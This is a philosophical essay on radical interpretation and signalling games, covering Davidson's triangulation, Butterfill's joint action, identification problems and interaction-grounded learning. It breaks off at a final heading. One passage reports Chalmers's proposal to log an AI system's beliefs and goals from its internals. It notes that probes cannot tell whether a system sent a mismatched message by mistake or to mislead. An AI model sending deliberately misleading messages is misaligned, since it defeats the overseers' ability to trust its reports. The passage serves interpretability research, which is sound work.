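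Following this suggestion, the stranger in the street can put the cards aside for a while and watch Wiske close the windows when it rains and hang out the washing when it is sunny. When he comes back to the cards, he will have some idea of what she wants and of what she can tell about the weather for herself.

Lewis's principle of charity is also easier to defend than a flat rule that speakers are mostly right. Under his principle, we should expect someone who has always had misleading evidence to be wrong, because we would have been misled too in his place. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically. His question would have been the right one if Karl were a unique being, but there are others of Karl's kind.

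### Does charity assume the answer?

An interpreter wants to find out what a speaker believes and means. Following the principle of charity, he assumes that the speaker believes roughly what he would believe himself, and infers the meanings from those beliefs. To a critic, he seems to be assuming half of what he wanted to find out. If the speaker had strange beliefs or wants, the method could produce a fluent but completely mistaken translation.

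McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, also argues against the principle of charity. If interpreters had to find speakers mostly right, the sceptic could not even raise the worry that we might be mostly wrong about the external world. McGinn thinks this worry obviously does arise, and concludes that charity cannot be a requirement. He proposes that the interpreter first work out what the speaker perceives, and only then ascribe beliefs and meanings. This is attractive because an interpreter can often tell what someone can see from where he is standing. But it assumes that his eyes, or whatever he has in place of them, pick out the same features as ours.

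The usual reply to the charge of assuming the answer is that the interpreter tries out beliefs, desires and meanings together, instead of settling the beliefs first and deriving the meanings from them. He keeps the combination that makes the best sense of everything the speaker does. According to Verheggen, Davidson came to insist that the aim is to make the speaker as intelligible as possible, which is different from making her agree with us.

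To test the reply, suppose again that Karla's sentence means that the sun is shining and that she is always wrong about the weather. On rainy days she also puts on a raincoat and closes the windows. Since she supposedly thinks it is sunny, she must like wearing raincoats in the sun and dislike fresh air on fine days. This reading requires another odd desire for each new piece of behaviour, while the ordinary reading requires only the wish to stay dry. The reply makes progress, because no single fact about the sentence could have favoured one reading over the other.

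However, this solves only part of the problem. The strange reading still fits everything if we reverse her desires along with her beliefs and meanings, and the same trade-off between goals and meanings appears in formal models. We reject that reading because we are reluctant to attribute such desires to anyone, which is again a form of charity. Requiring her to be rational is not enough to rule it out, because almost any behaviour is rational given suitable beliefs and desires. Still, the joint solution lets the interpreter assume much less, perhaps only that the speaker perceives and wants much the same sort of things as other creatures of a familiar kind. That assumption is reasonable for monkeys and for Wiske, but how reasonable it is for anything else depends on what we already know about that thing.

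### Triangulation

Charity has a further gap, because the interpreter can't say that Karla is right about what she is responding to without knowing what that is. *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* (Montminy, 2003) discusses a Robinson Crusoe who has spent his whole life alone and says "banana" when there is a banana in front of him. Both the fruit and the light that reaches his eyes cause him to say it. We naturally choose the fruit as what he is responding to. In his work after 1982, Davidson asked what makes this the right choice.

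Davidson's answer was *triangulation*. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes a passage in which Davidson describes a three-way relation: creatures react at the same time to the same things in the world and to each other's reactions. Montminy explains what this requires when a second person, Friday, joins Robinson. Robinson and Friday must each find bananas similar to one another, and Friday must also find Robinson's responses to bananas similar to one another. Friday can then trace one line from Robinson and another from himself to their common cause, the banana.

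Davidson argued for the much stronger conclusion that a creature that has never communicated has no thoughts. In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen (2020) reconstructs his argument in thirteen steps, summarized below.

1. What we mean by our most basic words depends partly on what typically causes us to use them.
2. Those causes are ambiguous in two ways. They lie at many distances, from the nerve endings to the fruit and beyond, and at any one distance there are many aspects, such as a thing's colour, its shape or its surface.
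3. For a creature that has always been alone, nothing singles out one of these causes.
4. A second creature that responds to the same thing, and to the first creature, settles the distance. Two animals can do this without language.
5. The aspect is still open, because any collection of causes has endless properties in common. The speaker herself has to treat some causes as alike, and for that she needs to distinguish what seems alike to her from what is alike.
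6. Two people who talk can disagree about this, and neither can settle the matter just by saying so. Someone who has always been alone has nobody to disagree with, so whatever seems right to her will count as right.
7. So only someone who has communicated with another person can have a language, or thoughts with definite contents.

Davidson compared a lone creature to someone bolted to the ground. That person could see what direction things were in but, with only one viewpoint, could give no content to the question of how far away they were.

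Triangulation needs two creatures that both respond to the object, so an interpreter can use a responder as the second viewpoint only if the responder reacts to the object as well as to the signal. When a vervet that can see the leopard hears another vervet call, both animals are responding to the leopard. Wiske responds only to the card, so her raincoat does not give the stranger evidence about the weather independent of the card. Responders in most signalling games also respond only to the signal.

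Two people's similar reactions may have more than one common cause. Ludwig considers two people watching television on a couch. The programme's subject is a common cause of their reactions, but so are the broadcast signal, the screen, the light in front of it and, ultimately, the Big Bang. Davidson suggested taking the nearest common cause, which in this case would be the light.

Montminy doubts that triangulation can exclude the stimulations at all. We can't appeal to the way Friday groups bananas together, because he may be grouping his own stimulations. Montminy also asks why Friday has to turn up if a common cause is what matters. If Friday, on landing, would find Robinson responding to bananas, then it seems Robinson was responding to bananas all along. At most, then, a thinker has to be capable of triangulating. Montminy adds that the remaining ambiguity is no worse than the one between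 rabbits and rabbit parts, which Davidson accepted as harmless.

*Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World* (Briscoe, 2007) contrasts Davidson with Daniel Dennett. For Dennett, a creature has beliefs if ascribing them usefully explains and predicts what it does, even if no one ever ascribes them, so a new interpreter can discover beliefs that were already there. Davidson's view implies that the creature has no beliefs to discover unless someone has already been interpreting it.

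Step 6 also has critics. Ludwig imagines taking something on a hillside for a man, then walking closer and finding that it is a small withered tree. He has to give up his earlier belief, and if he has the idea of a false belief, he can use it here without consulting anybody. Briscoe similarly holds that reasoning by oneself requires the distinction between how things seem and how they are.

### Is the triangle circular?

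Triangulation seems to explain thought by appealing to creatures that already think. Lasonen and Marvan (2004) ask in *Davidson's Triangulation* whether this is viciously circular. They distinguish three charges of circularity, argue that Davidson can answer two, and suggest an answer to the third.

Much of their defence concerns a learner whom other people can correct until she goes on as they do, which does not require her to have any thoughts yet. They can also judge her reactions by their own standards of similarity before she is aware of any such standards. So the teaching does not presuppose what it is meant to produce. They also argue that Davidson does not have to say that a response is correct simply because everyone agrees on it. They admit that their defence makes it unclear why the second creature has to be a speaker or a thinker while the learner is still unaware of the three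 corners of the triangle. Until somebody explains this, the triangle is a better account of how a newcomer joins a practice than of how the practice began. Charles Morris found a similar circle in Mead's account, where taking another's role already requires symbols.

Ludwig finds a different circularity in Davidson's triangulation argument. The argument assumes that something we can specify independently fixes what a creature is thinking. Davidson assumed this because he held that language is public and that thought requires language. But he based his claim that thought requires language partly on the triangulation argument.

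Ludwig also argues that a second creature adds nothing. In Ludwig's thought experiment, a freak of physics creates an exact duplicate of you, called Robin, on a desert island. Robin behaves as you would. When she returns to a blackberry bush and finds it bare, she makes sounds like "Damn, I thought there were more berries here". The obvious way to interpret her is the way we would interpret you. But if some radically different interpretation fits her behaviour equally well, the facts about her alone do not settle what she thinks.

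Suppose a duplicate of your best friend, called Friday, lives on the far side of the same island. If Robin has a radical interpretation, so does he. One day they meet and appear to argue about whether they have been to this bush before. The obvious interpretations of the two fit together, but Ludwig sees no reason why the radical ones should not fit together too. So if Robin's interpretation was indeterminate when she was considered alone, it is still indeterminate when she and Friday are considered together.

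Verheggen replies that Ludwig is asking the wrong question, because he asks which interpretations of Robin alone, and of the pair, would fit from a neutral observer's point of view. On her reading, the argument concerns what a speaker can do from her own point of view. We assume for the sake of argument that a lone creature has thoughts, find that she could not objectively settle a disagreement with herself, and conclude that she has no thoughts after all. We can make sense of two speakers settling a disagreement objectively. Verheggen accepts that nobody can give this account entirely from the outside. She also holds that we cannot interpret Robin and Friday either unless we can interact with them, because we could not tell which aspects of their surroundings they were talking about.

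Ludwig seems to have the better argument about Robin. She can act on a wrong answer and go hungry, which checks her opinion independently of what she thinks. Verheggen's claim is also hard to test because it appeals to a point of view from within. But neither view helps an outside interpreter much. If Verheggen is right, watching a sender and a responder will never be enough, and the interpreter has to join in. If Ludwig is right, the responder's presence does not remove any ambiguity that was there in principle. Ludwig grants that in practice we would find only one workable interpretation of Robin, but she is a copy of one of us, and we would start from our interpretation of the original.

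### The Gricean circle

Signals pose an extra difficulty that the rabbit and banana examples do not show. Paul Grice proposed in 1957 that a person means something by an act when he intends it to affect an audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. If Suske leaves a wet umbrella in the hall, Wiske may conclude that it is raining, but he need not have meant anything by it. When he holds up the green card, he is counting on her to recognize what he is trying to communicate.

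In *Interacting Mindreaders*, Butterfill describes the problem of *opaque means*, in which an observer cannot identify the goal of an action because he does not know what the action is a means to. We usually work out the goal by considering what the action would normally achieve and looking for an outcome that such an agent would want and could not get more easily in another way. An observer who has used a lemon squeezer can see what someone else is doing with one. But if he has never come across a *lame*, the blade bakers use to score a loaf so that it does not crack, he may watch someone use one and have no idea why.

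Communicative acts are especially prone to this problem because they typically work as means only when other people recognise them as means. Butterfill calls this a Gricean circle. A raincoat keeps off the rain whatever anyone thinks about raincoats, but a green card gets Wiske to put hers on only because she already takes the card as telling her to, or as telling her something that gives her a reason to. The stranger therefore cannot find out what the card is good for by examining it, however carefully he does so.

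Butterfill illustrates the difference with an experiment by Hare and Tomasello in which chimpanzees had to work out which of two containers hid a reward. They found the reward easily after seeing another chimpanzee try and fail to reach the right container, but did not reliably find it when a human helpfully pointed at the container. One of several possible explanations is that the chimpanzees could see what a reach might achieve but not what a point might.

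Butterfill thinks someone who can take part can get around the problem. For example, a new father is struggling to get a twin pram onto a bus, and the street is too noisy to talk. A passing stranger takes hold of the front wheels, catches his eye, raises her eyebrows and smiles. The father can reason as follows.

1. She is about to attempt some joint action or other with me.
2. I am not about to change the one goal that I am pursuing.
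3. So a goal of her actions will be my goal, which is to get the pram onto the bus.

Butterfill calls this inference *your-goal-is-my-goal*. It works even when the observer cannot see how an action serves the goal. If she tips the pram in a way that looks to the father like taking it off the bus, he still has some reason to think she is helping to get it on board.

It can also work when the two people's beliefs differ. Suppose one closed box contains a cat and another an owl, and Ayesha wants the cat. She wrongly thinks you know the cat is in the south box. If she merely watches you reach for the north box, she will conclude that you want the owl. But if you have shown her that you are ready to help, she can conclude that you are reaching for the cat, and so learn that it is in the north box.

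The inference is not deductive, and Butterfill lists ways it can go wrong. The stranger may have mistaken the father's goal. She may know his goal but have other plans, for instance if she disapproves and is trying to divert him. People's readiness to help strangers also varies from place to place. The inference is safer when only one goal is obvious, as when a cook is working through a pile of carrots in a tidy kitchen, than when half-prepared ingredients for several dishes lie about. The advantage for the father is that the stranger does the difficult part. If she has correctly worked out what he wants, he need not work out what she is thinking.

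A bystander cannot use this inference, because its second premise is about one's own goal. The bystander can use a related one: she is about to act jointly with the father, his goal is to get the pram onto the bus, so that is her goal too. But the bystander has to find out the father's goal by observation, and we often know what we are trying to do when we could not have worked it out by watching someone else make the same movements. To use this related inference, the stranger across the street from Suske and Wiske would still have to work out what Wiske wants.

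Suppose he crosses the street. He is about to go out and wants to stay dry, and Suske smiles at him and holds up a green card. He can infer that the card is meant to help him stay dry, which he couldn't have learned by watching, but he still doesn't know whether to take a coat. Butterfill's examples of gestures depend on the learner already linking the gesture with its object, as one can by following a pointing finger to a container. A green card has no such link to rain or sun. An interpreter can therefore infer the purpose of a signal this way, but has to learn an arbitrary code by some other means.

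The interpreter also needs grounds for the first premise. Butterfill argues that smiles and engaging gestures can indicate readiness to act together much as they indicate emotions, so one can recognise this readiness without knowing what anyone in particular believes or wants. This is plausible between people at a bus stop, but an interpreter who meets an agent with an unfamiliar face, or no face, would have to establish that it was offering to help before he could learn anything from the offer.

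### Interpreting a system from the inside

Quine and Davidson restricted their interpreters to behaviour. Lewis's interpreter could use any physical fact about Karl, including the state of his brain, though Lewis did not think of this as a task anyone could carry out in real life. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, points out that AI systems are different, because their developers can know nearly everything about the computation. He therefore describes a further version of the problem, *computational* interpretation. The interpreter starts with a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment, and tries to work out its *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition, for example the belief that it is hot outside. Chalmers allows for looser versions of these attitudes, so that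 one can speak of a system's goals and its model of the world without first deciding whether it has a mind.

His long-term aim is what he calls *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log has to list whole propositions, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also has to list the attitude, because believing that a disaster has happened is very different from aiming to bring it about.

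Chalmers finds that most theories of what an internal state represents draw on two ideas, what the state carries information about and how the system uses it. These resemble two ways of interpreting a signal from outside, by relating it to states of the world or to the responses it elicits. Unlike someone observing from outside, however, an experimenter can change the internal state directly.

In one of Chalmers's examples, researchers led by Kenneth Li trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell from the network's activity whether there was a black tile on a given square. Such a correlation might be an accident, but when the researchers altered the activity so that it corresponded to a white tile on that square, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Davidson's interpreter had to assume that the speaker's beliefs matched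 the world in order to work out what the speaker's words meant. Here an experimenter can change something like a belief, leave the world as it is, and see what the system does.

Existing methods are still far from producing a thought log. Standard probes need separate training for each proposition, so they cannot reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. Researchers use causal tracing to look for the part of a language model that matters most when it completes a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". By adjusting that part, they got a model to answer "Rome" and to recommend flying to Rome to see the tower. But the same model did not answer with the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called", so they may have changed something more fragile than a belief.

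Chalmers also notes that this research has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. That is a serious omission for someone trying to understand a system's messages. Suppose a system's internal state indicates rain, but it sends a message that it uses on sunny days. A probe for beliefs can reveal the mismatch, but it can't show whether the system sent the message by mistake or to mislead, because that depends on the system's goals.

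## What a record of signals and responses can settle in formal models

Goals matter just as much to an interpreter who sees only behaviour, and the signalling game lets us work out how much depends on them. Suppose the stranger never hears the forecast or sees the weather, and has only a long list of cards and outfits. In this list, Wiske takes a raincoat after every green card and sunglasses after every red one.

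### The circle of payoffs and meaning

The stranger may know that the players are good at the game and that both do well when Wiske wears the raincoat in rain and the sunglasses in sun. He can then reason that the raincoat was the right choice, so rain was on the way, so green means rain. But suppose he knows instead that they are equally good players who are testing clothing. They do well when Wiske wears the raincoat in sun, to see how fast it fades, and the sunglasses in rain, to see whether they mist up. He would then conclude from the same list of cards and outfits that green means sun.

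The stranger can also infer the payoffs from the code. If someone tells him that green means rain, he can conclude that Suske and Wiske want the raincoat out when it rains. But he needs to know either the code or the payoffs to infer the other, because he can't work out either from the list alone.

To put this in symbols, let σ be Suske's code, which takes each state to a signal, let ρ be Wiske's rule, which takes each signal to an act, and let β take each state to the act that pays. In a signalling system, ρ(σ(state)) = β(state) for every state. The list shows the stranger only ρ. If he knows one of the other two, he can solve for the last:

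σ = ρ⁻¹∘β,  β = ρ∘σ.

The same trade-off appears by degrees when the responder is unsure. Let *p* be the probability that Wiske gives to rain after seeing a green card. Let *R* be how much better off she is with a raincoat than with sunglasses if it rains, and *S* how much better off she is with sunglasses if it is sunny. She takes the coat if

*p*·*R* > (1 − *p*)·*S*.

The two sides are 0.8 and 0.2 if *p* is 0.8 and *R* and *S* are both 1, and also if *p* is 0.2, *R* is 4 and *S* is ¼. In the first case she thinks rain is likely, and in the second she thinks it unlikely but hates getting wet. She takes the coat in both cases, and would leave it at home for the same bribe. So the stranger cannot tell from her choices whether she took the card to mean "probably rain" or "probably sun".

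Economists call this the identification problem. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, traces it to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who proposed to measure how strongly people believe things by the bets they will accept. Whether someone accepts a bet also depends on how much she wants the prize, so both men had to assume something about wants to measure beliefs. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to recover both beliefs and wants from a person's choices. But Tsakas (2022) explains in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that this works only if we assume a prize is worth the same to the person whatever the state of the world. Savage admitted in a letter that the problem was serious and that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

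Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and who privately gives him a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it would be worth three times as much, she will bet on his recovery as if she thought the chance were 25 percent.

Tsakas's solution is to ask her about something else, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose a drug trial gives her husband either a promising new drug or a placebo, with equal chances, and nobody tells her which. She cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once he has recovered, it makes no difference to her which he took. Her bets on drug or placebo, made separately for the case where he recovers and the case where he does not, therefore reveal her beliefs without distortion. If she believes his chance of recovery is 30 percent on the drug and 10 percent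 on the placebo, her bets will imply a 25 percent probability that he took the placebo if he recovers and about 56 percent if he does not. These two figures average out to the known 50 percent only if his overall chance of recovery is 20 percent. By Bayes' rule, his chance on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 10 percent, which matches her belief.

This is a good method for an economist who can interview people, but the stranger would first have to explain the trial and the conditional bets to Wiske, and he has no language to do it in.

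Tsakas also assumes that people choose sensibly given what they believe and want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They prove that there is no unique way to split an agent's behaviour into a goal and a method of pursuing it, however many environments we observe it in. Wiske's raincoats are consistent with a woman who wants to stay dry and chooses well, but also with one who wants to get soaked and always picks the outfit that serves her worst. Preferring simple explanations does not reliably identify the true split either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the interpreter needs assumptions that he cannot derive from observation alone, and the principle of charity is one way to supply them.

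### More than two states

With *n* states, *n* signals and *n* acts, Suske can choose any of *n* cards for the first kind of weather, any of the remaining *n* − 1 for the second, and so on. This gives him *n*! one-to-one codes, which is 6 for three states, 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten. For each code, exactly one strategy for Wiske completes a signalling system.

If the stranger knows the payoffs and trusts the players to do well, a full list of signals and acts narrows the *n*! possible codes to one. Without knowing the payoffs, he cannot exclude any code, because for every code there is some assignment of right acts to states under which Suske and Wiske have been playing perfectly.

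Skyrms considers a game with two states and two signals. In each state, sending one of the signals reduces the sender's payoff by 0.3 and sending the other doesn't reduce it, and the signals swap roles between the states. One code therefore never reduces the sender's payoff and the other always does, but both are strict equilibria. An interpreter who knew all these reductions would have a reason to expect the first code, but he could not rule out the second.

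Three or more states also allow *partial pooling*, in which the sender uses one signal for several states and leaves another unused. Suppose that rain, snow and sun are equally likely and call for a raincoat, boots and sunglasses. Suske shows green for rain and red for both snow and sun, and never shows his white card. Wiske takes the raincoat on green and the sunglasses on red. She can do no better, since red leaves snow and sun equally likely. A stranger who knows the payoffs and assumes he is watching a signalling system will read red as "sun" and be wrong half the time. His only clue is that Wiske never wears boots, which could also mean that it never snows. According to Skyrms, simulated populations end up in such equilibria from a substantial share of starting points, even when all the states are equally likely. The stranger therefore has to know how well the players are doing as well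 as what they want.

### Working back from a listener's route

Cope and McBurney (2025) start from known payoffs and try to recover the code in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*. They compare their interpreter, which they call a learner, to an infant who hears adults talk about things it can't see.

In their example, a speaker sees which tile of a grid is the goal, and a listener has to get there. The listener knows its own position and receives a message of four binary digits from the speaker. The pair loses a point for each step and gains one for reaching the goal. The learner knows these rules. It sees the message and the listener's moves, but not the goal or where the listener started.

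Suppose the grid is four tiles by four, and the listener hears "0011" and goes right, right and up. An optimal listener never wastes a step, so it must have started in one of the two leftmost columns, with room to move right twice. It can't have started in the top row, where moving up would have left it in place. That leaves six possible starting tiles. Applying the three moves to each gives six possible goals, in the two rightmost columns and the top three rows, so this one observation reduces the candidates from sixteen to six.

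The learner can then combine observations, because the goal "0011" stands for must be a candidate every time the message occurs. Suppose that on another day the listener hears "0011" and goes down and left. That route can only end in the three leftmost columns and the bottom three rows, which leaves two of the six tiles. On a third day, the listener goes up twice. That route can only end in the top two rows, which leaves one tile.

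Three short walks are enough here because the learner starts with so much knowledge. It assumes that the listener wants the reward and is good at getting it, which is an algorithmic version of the principle of charity. It also has to know what each move does. A learner that swapped left and right would infer the mirror image of the correct tile, and every walk would be consistent with that answer.

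The listener may also have several equally good routes, since it can make two moves right and one move up in any order. Cope and McBurney call two pairs of speaker and listener *environment-level* equivalent if they make the same moves in every situation, whatever messages they use. Such pairs are also *communication-level* equivalent if relabelling the messages one for one turns one pair's code into the other's.

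They illustrate the difference with a speaker who says "go up" and another who says "go to tile 9". On a grid of 25 tiles, the first speaker needs four messages, one for each direction, and the second needs 25, so neither code is just a relabelling of the other. "Go up" fits only a listener that takes the upward part of its route first, while "go to tile 9" leaves the route open. The learner can therefore rule out "go up" if the listener sets off to the right, but both readings remain if it sets off upwards. This resembles the contrast between commands and reports, except that here the listener's choice of route sometimes shows which reading is correct.

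To use the method, the learner has to check whether any optimal pair would have produced the observed moves. This may take too much computation when there are many optimal pairs. The learner can reduce the computation by considering only some of them, but the inference fails if it leaves out the way these agents actually move.

Cope and McBurney also trained a neural network to decode messages without listing all the possibilities. It works in four steps.

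1. It guesses the goal from the message alone.
2. It guesses the listener's starting tile from the message and the moves.
3. It plays the round through from that start, and at each step works out what an optimal listener would do there.
4. It compares these moves with the recorded ones and adjusts its guesses to reduce the mismatch.

The network was trained without the true goal locations. On a grid of 25 tiles, its accuracy settled at about 50 percent, compared with 4 percent for random guessing. It gave a single answer for each goal, which was exactly right for 12 of the 25 goals, one step off for another 12, and within two steps for the last. Cope and McBurney take the near misses as evidence that the network had picked up some similarity of meaning between messages. It may have, but a goal one tile away requires nearly the same moves, so training would have corrected such errors only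 weakly.

The test was also easier than the problem it represents. The experimenters, rather than the agents, chose the messages, giving each goal its own fixed, arbitrary one. The listener in the demonstrations followed the same trained policy that the decoder used to interpret its moves, so the decoder already knew which of several equally good routes the listener would prefer. Each round used only one message, and the speaker and listener saw nothing in common, so a message's meaning could not depend on shared context. Even with these advantages, the decoder placed more than half the goals on the wrong tile.

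### Interpreting reactions to one's own acts

Cope and McBurney's learner only watches. An interpreter who takes part can try something and see how others react, but must then work out which reactions are favourable. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, prove that under certain assumptions a learner can do this without being told whether it was right. Their intended applications include a smart speaker that learns how a particular user expresses pleasure or annoyance, and a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals. Here the user is the sender, and the state being signalled is whether the learner has just done the right thing.

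In each round, the learner sees a context, picks one of *K* acts and receives some feedback, such as a sound, a gesture or a brain recording. The act also earns a reward of 1 or 0, which the learner never sees. The learner has to jointly find a *policy*, π, that chooses acts, and a *decoder*, ψ, that turns feedback into an estimate of the reward. Xie and colleagues make three assumptions.

1. The feedback carries information about the reward.
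2. Once the reward is given, the feedback does not depend on the context or the act. A pleased user reacts in the same way whatever it was that pleased her.
3. Acts chosen at random usually fail.

The learner cannot simply look for the policy and decoder with the highest estimated reward, because a decoder that treats all feedback as approval would always win. Xie and colleagues therefore maximise the improvement in estimated reward over acting at random. Let *V*(π) be the true average reward of a policy, *V*₀ the true average reward of acting at random, and Δψ the difference between the decoder's average estimate when the reward is 1 and when it is 0. By the second assumption, a policy can affect the feedback only by changing how often the reward is 1. The improvement therefore comes to

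[*V*(π) − *V*₀] · Δψ.

The learner can measure this product from its own records, although it cannot observe either factor. The product is large if the learner does much better than chance and reads the feedback correctly. It is also positive when both factors are negative. For example, if a learner mistakes annoyance for approval and acts to cause more annoyance, its estimated reward will rise.

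The third assumption is meant to exclude this swap. Suppose exactly one act is right in each context and the feedback is perfectly clear, so Δψ can range from −1 to 1. Acting at random then succeeds with probability 1/*K*. The correct decoder with the best policy scores (1 − 1/*K*) × 1, and the reversed decoder with the worst policy scores (0 − 1/*K*) × (−1), which is 1/*K*.

| Number of acts | Correct reading, best policy | Reversed reading, worst policy |
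|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With two acts, the scores stay tied however much data there is. For example, if the stranger hands Wiske either a raincoat or sunglasses at random each morning, and she answers with one of two noises, he hears each noise about half the time. He can learn to get either noise from her at will and still not know which one is "thank you". If he instead chooses at random from ten garments, only one of which suits the weather, the noise he hears about one morning in ten is "thank you".

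Xie and colleagues prove that when the correct reading scores higher than the reversed one, a learner with enough data gets as close as we like to the best policy. Its shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Early on, the learner may still settle on the reversed reading, and the closer the two scores are, the longer it has to act at random before it can rule that reading out.

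*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) states that learning is impossible unless something breaks the symmetry between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. In this theorem, prior knowledge about payoffs breaks the symmetry. The learner assumes that success is rare, and so concludes that the rarer kind of reaction is the good one. If nine garments in ten suited the weather, the stranger using this method would mistake Wiske's thanks for a complaint. The circle of payoffs and meaning remains, but a learner can escape it by knowing only roughly how often random acts succeed, which is much less than Cope and McBurney's learner knew.

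Xie and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits. The learner saw a picture of a digit and chose one of ten labels. If the label was right, the feedback was a picture of a handwritten 1, and if it was wrong, a picture of a handwritten 0. The learner was not told which picture meant that the label was right. After 60,000 examples, it labelled 82.2 percent of new digits correctly, averaged over 16 runs. A learner that was told after each choice whether it had been right reached 85.6 percent, and one that was given all the correct labels reached 90.6 percent. The first two learners' results varied by more than four percentage points from run to run, which is more than the gap between them, so not being told what the feedback meant made little difference to accuracy.

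In this test, a program could also have sorted the feedback into two groups and treated the smaller one as positive. Xie and colleagues show that sorting does not work in general, using ten environments numbered 0 to 9. In environment 3, the feedback is a picture of a 3 when the learner is right and of some other digit when it is wrong. A learner that labels at random is right one time in ten, so each digit makes up a tenth of its feedback in every environment. The feedback therefore looks the same in all ten environments, and any method that uses only the feedback must fail in at least one of them. A learner that also keeps track of what it did can work out which digit it can make more common by choosing its labels well. In environment 3, it can raise the share of 3s from a tenth to nearly all, but it cannot raise the share of any other digit nearly as much.

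The second assumption is the most restrictive. It fails if people differ in how they show approval or if the feedback contains the learner's own act. Zhang and colleagues let the feedback depend on the context, so that different users can react differently. Their learner first acts at random, then learns to infer from the context and the feedback which act it chose. When few acts are right, approval narrows this down far more than disapproval does. With ten acts and one right answer, approval leaves one possibility and disapproval leaves nine. The learner therefore treats feedback as approval when it makes the chosen act easy to identify. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works if, for a given user and reward, the feedback still does not depend on the act.

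Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025) solved a related problem with real people in *Self-Calibrating BCIs*. Each of 29 participants had a face in mind and looked at pictures of other faces while electrodes recorded their brain responses. The system learned, without labelled recordings, to rank faces by their resemblance to the one in the participant's mind. It also generated new faces, which 53 people in a user study could not tell from the target. Brain responses are cues rather than signals, because nobody sends them to inform anyone, but the interpreter faces the same difficulty.

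The learner's task is easier if it can check its own success. Juba and Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, argue that agents with no common language can communicate as long as their goals are compatible and they can verify whether they have reached them. An agent that can tell whether it is making progress can try one interpretation after another until something works. A stranger who dressed by Suske's cards and went out in the weather himself would soon learn how to use them, because he would know his own payoffs without having to interpret anyone else.

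### Responses to signals that nobody sends

The stranger's list contains only the signals Suske has sent. Suppose Suske also owns a blue card. If he showed it, Wiske would take an umbrella, which on windless days would suit them both better than the raincoat. But Suske believes she would laugh and go out with neither, so he never shows it and never learns that he is wrong.

This kind of situation is called a *self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993). In a Nash equilibrium, players do as well as they can given correct beliefs about one another's strategies. In a self-confirming equilibrium, they do as well as they can given their beliefs, but those beliefs have to be correct only about what actually happens in play. Players may be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise, and since nothing they see contradicts the mistake, it can last forever. Even if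 the stranger learned Suske's language and asked him about the blue card, Suske's answer would be sincere but false.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs "superstitions". They point out that people soon find evidence against a superstition that leads them to do something new, but not against one that keeps them from trying. In their example, an analyst is in much the same position as the stranger. Two countries normally grant foreign investors a monopoly. Occasionally one refuses, and the only investor then puts all its money into the other. From the records, the analyst calculates that a country that grants a monopoly generates 3.3 units of welfare on average and a country that refuses generates none, so he recommends monopolies. But the records include no case in which both countries refused at once. If they did,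 the investor would go on investing in both, and each country would generate 4 units.

If the analyst knew what the investor wanted, he could work out how it would respond when both countries refused. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine develop a version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use their knowledge of one another's payoffs to make such predictions, and it excludes some of the superstitions. This does not help with the blue card. Payoffs in the signalling game depend on the weather and the outfit, not the colour of the card, so Wiske's wish to stay dry is compatible with any response to blue. Her habits don't reveal her response to blue either, since a responder loses nothing by having a bad response to a signal that is never sent.

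The obvious remedy is to send the signal and observe the response, but *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2018) shows that slight pessimism can stop a sender from trying. In its example, a sender has a high or low type and can either stay out, for a payoff of 0, or send a signal that the responder answers with "up" or "down". A high-type sender gains 2 from "up" and loses 2 from "down". If it initially believes "down" has a 52 percent chance, it expects to lose about 0.1 by sending the signal. A sender that cares only about the present round therefore stays out forever and never learns how the responder would react. One that cares enough about the future tries the signal anyway, because a good response would let it keep gaining in every later round. In one version of the example, valuing the next round at 92 percent of the present one is enough.

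In that version, the responder at first takes the signal to mean that the sender is a low type and answers "down". As the high type keeps sending it, the responder revises this view and switches to "up". An interpreter who tested the responder only once, at the beginning, would have recorded a response that was about to change, and tests like this one would be part of the reason it changed.

How much the players see after each round also matters. Formenti proves that, for players who suspect their picture of the game may be wrong, more informative feedback leaves fewer self-confirming equilibria. If Suske could not see what Wiske was wearing, he could be permanently wrong even about the cards he does show. Fudenberg and Levine note that patient players will experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what happens immediately after a departure from the usual course of play, but that false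 beliefs about anything two or more steps away can persist. Suske might show the blue card and see Wiske take the umbrella, but he would still not know how she would then respond to a card that nobody has ever shown to a person with an umbrella.

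## Responders that copy the signal

So far the stranger has relied on Wiske to do something that suits one kind of weather better than another. Suppose she instead answers every card by holding up a card of the same colour, and the stranger never sees how she dresses. She is now a *copying responder*, one that reproduces the signal it receives. Her answers follow Suske's cards as closely as any response could, but the stranger can learn nothing from them about what the cards mean.

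### Twenty-four codes

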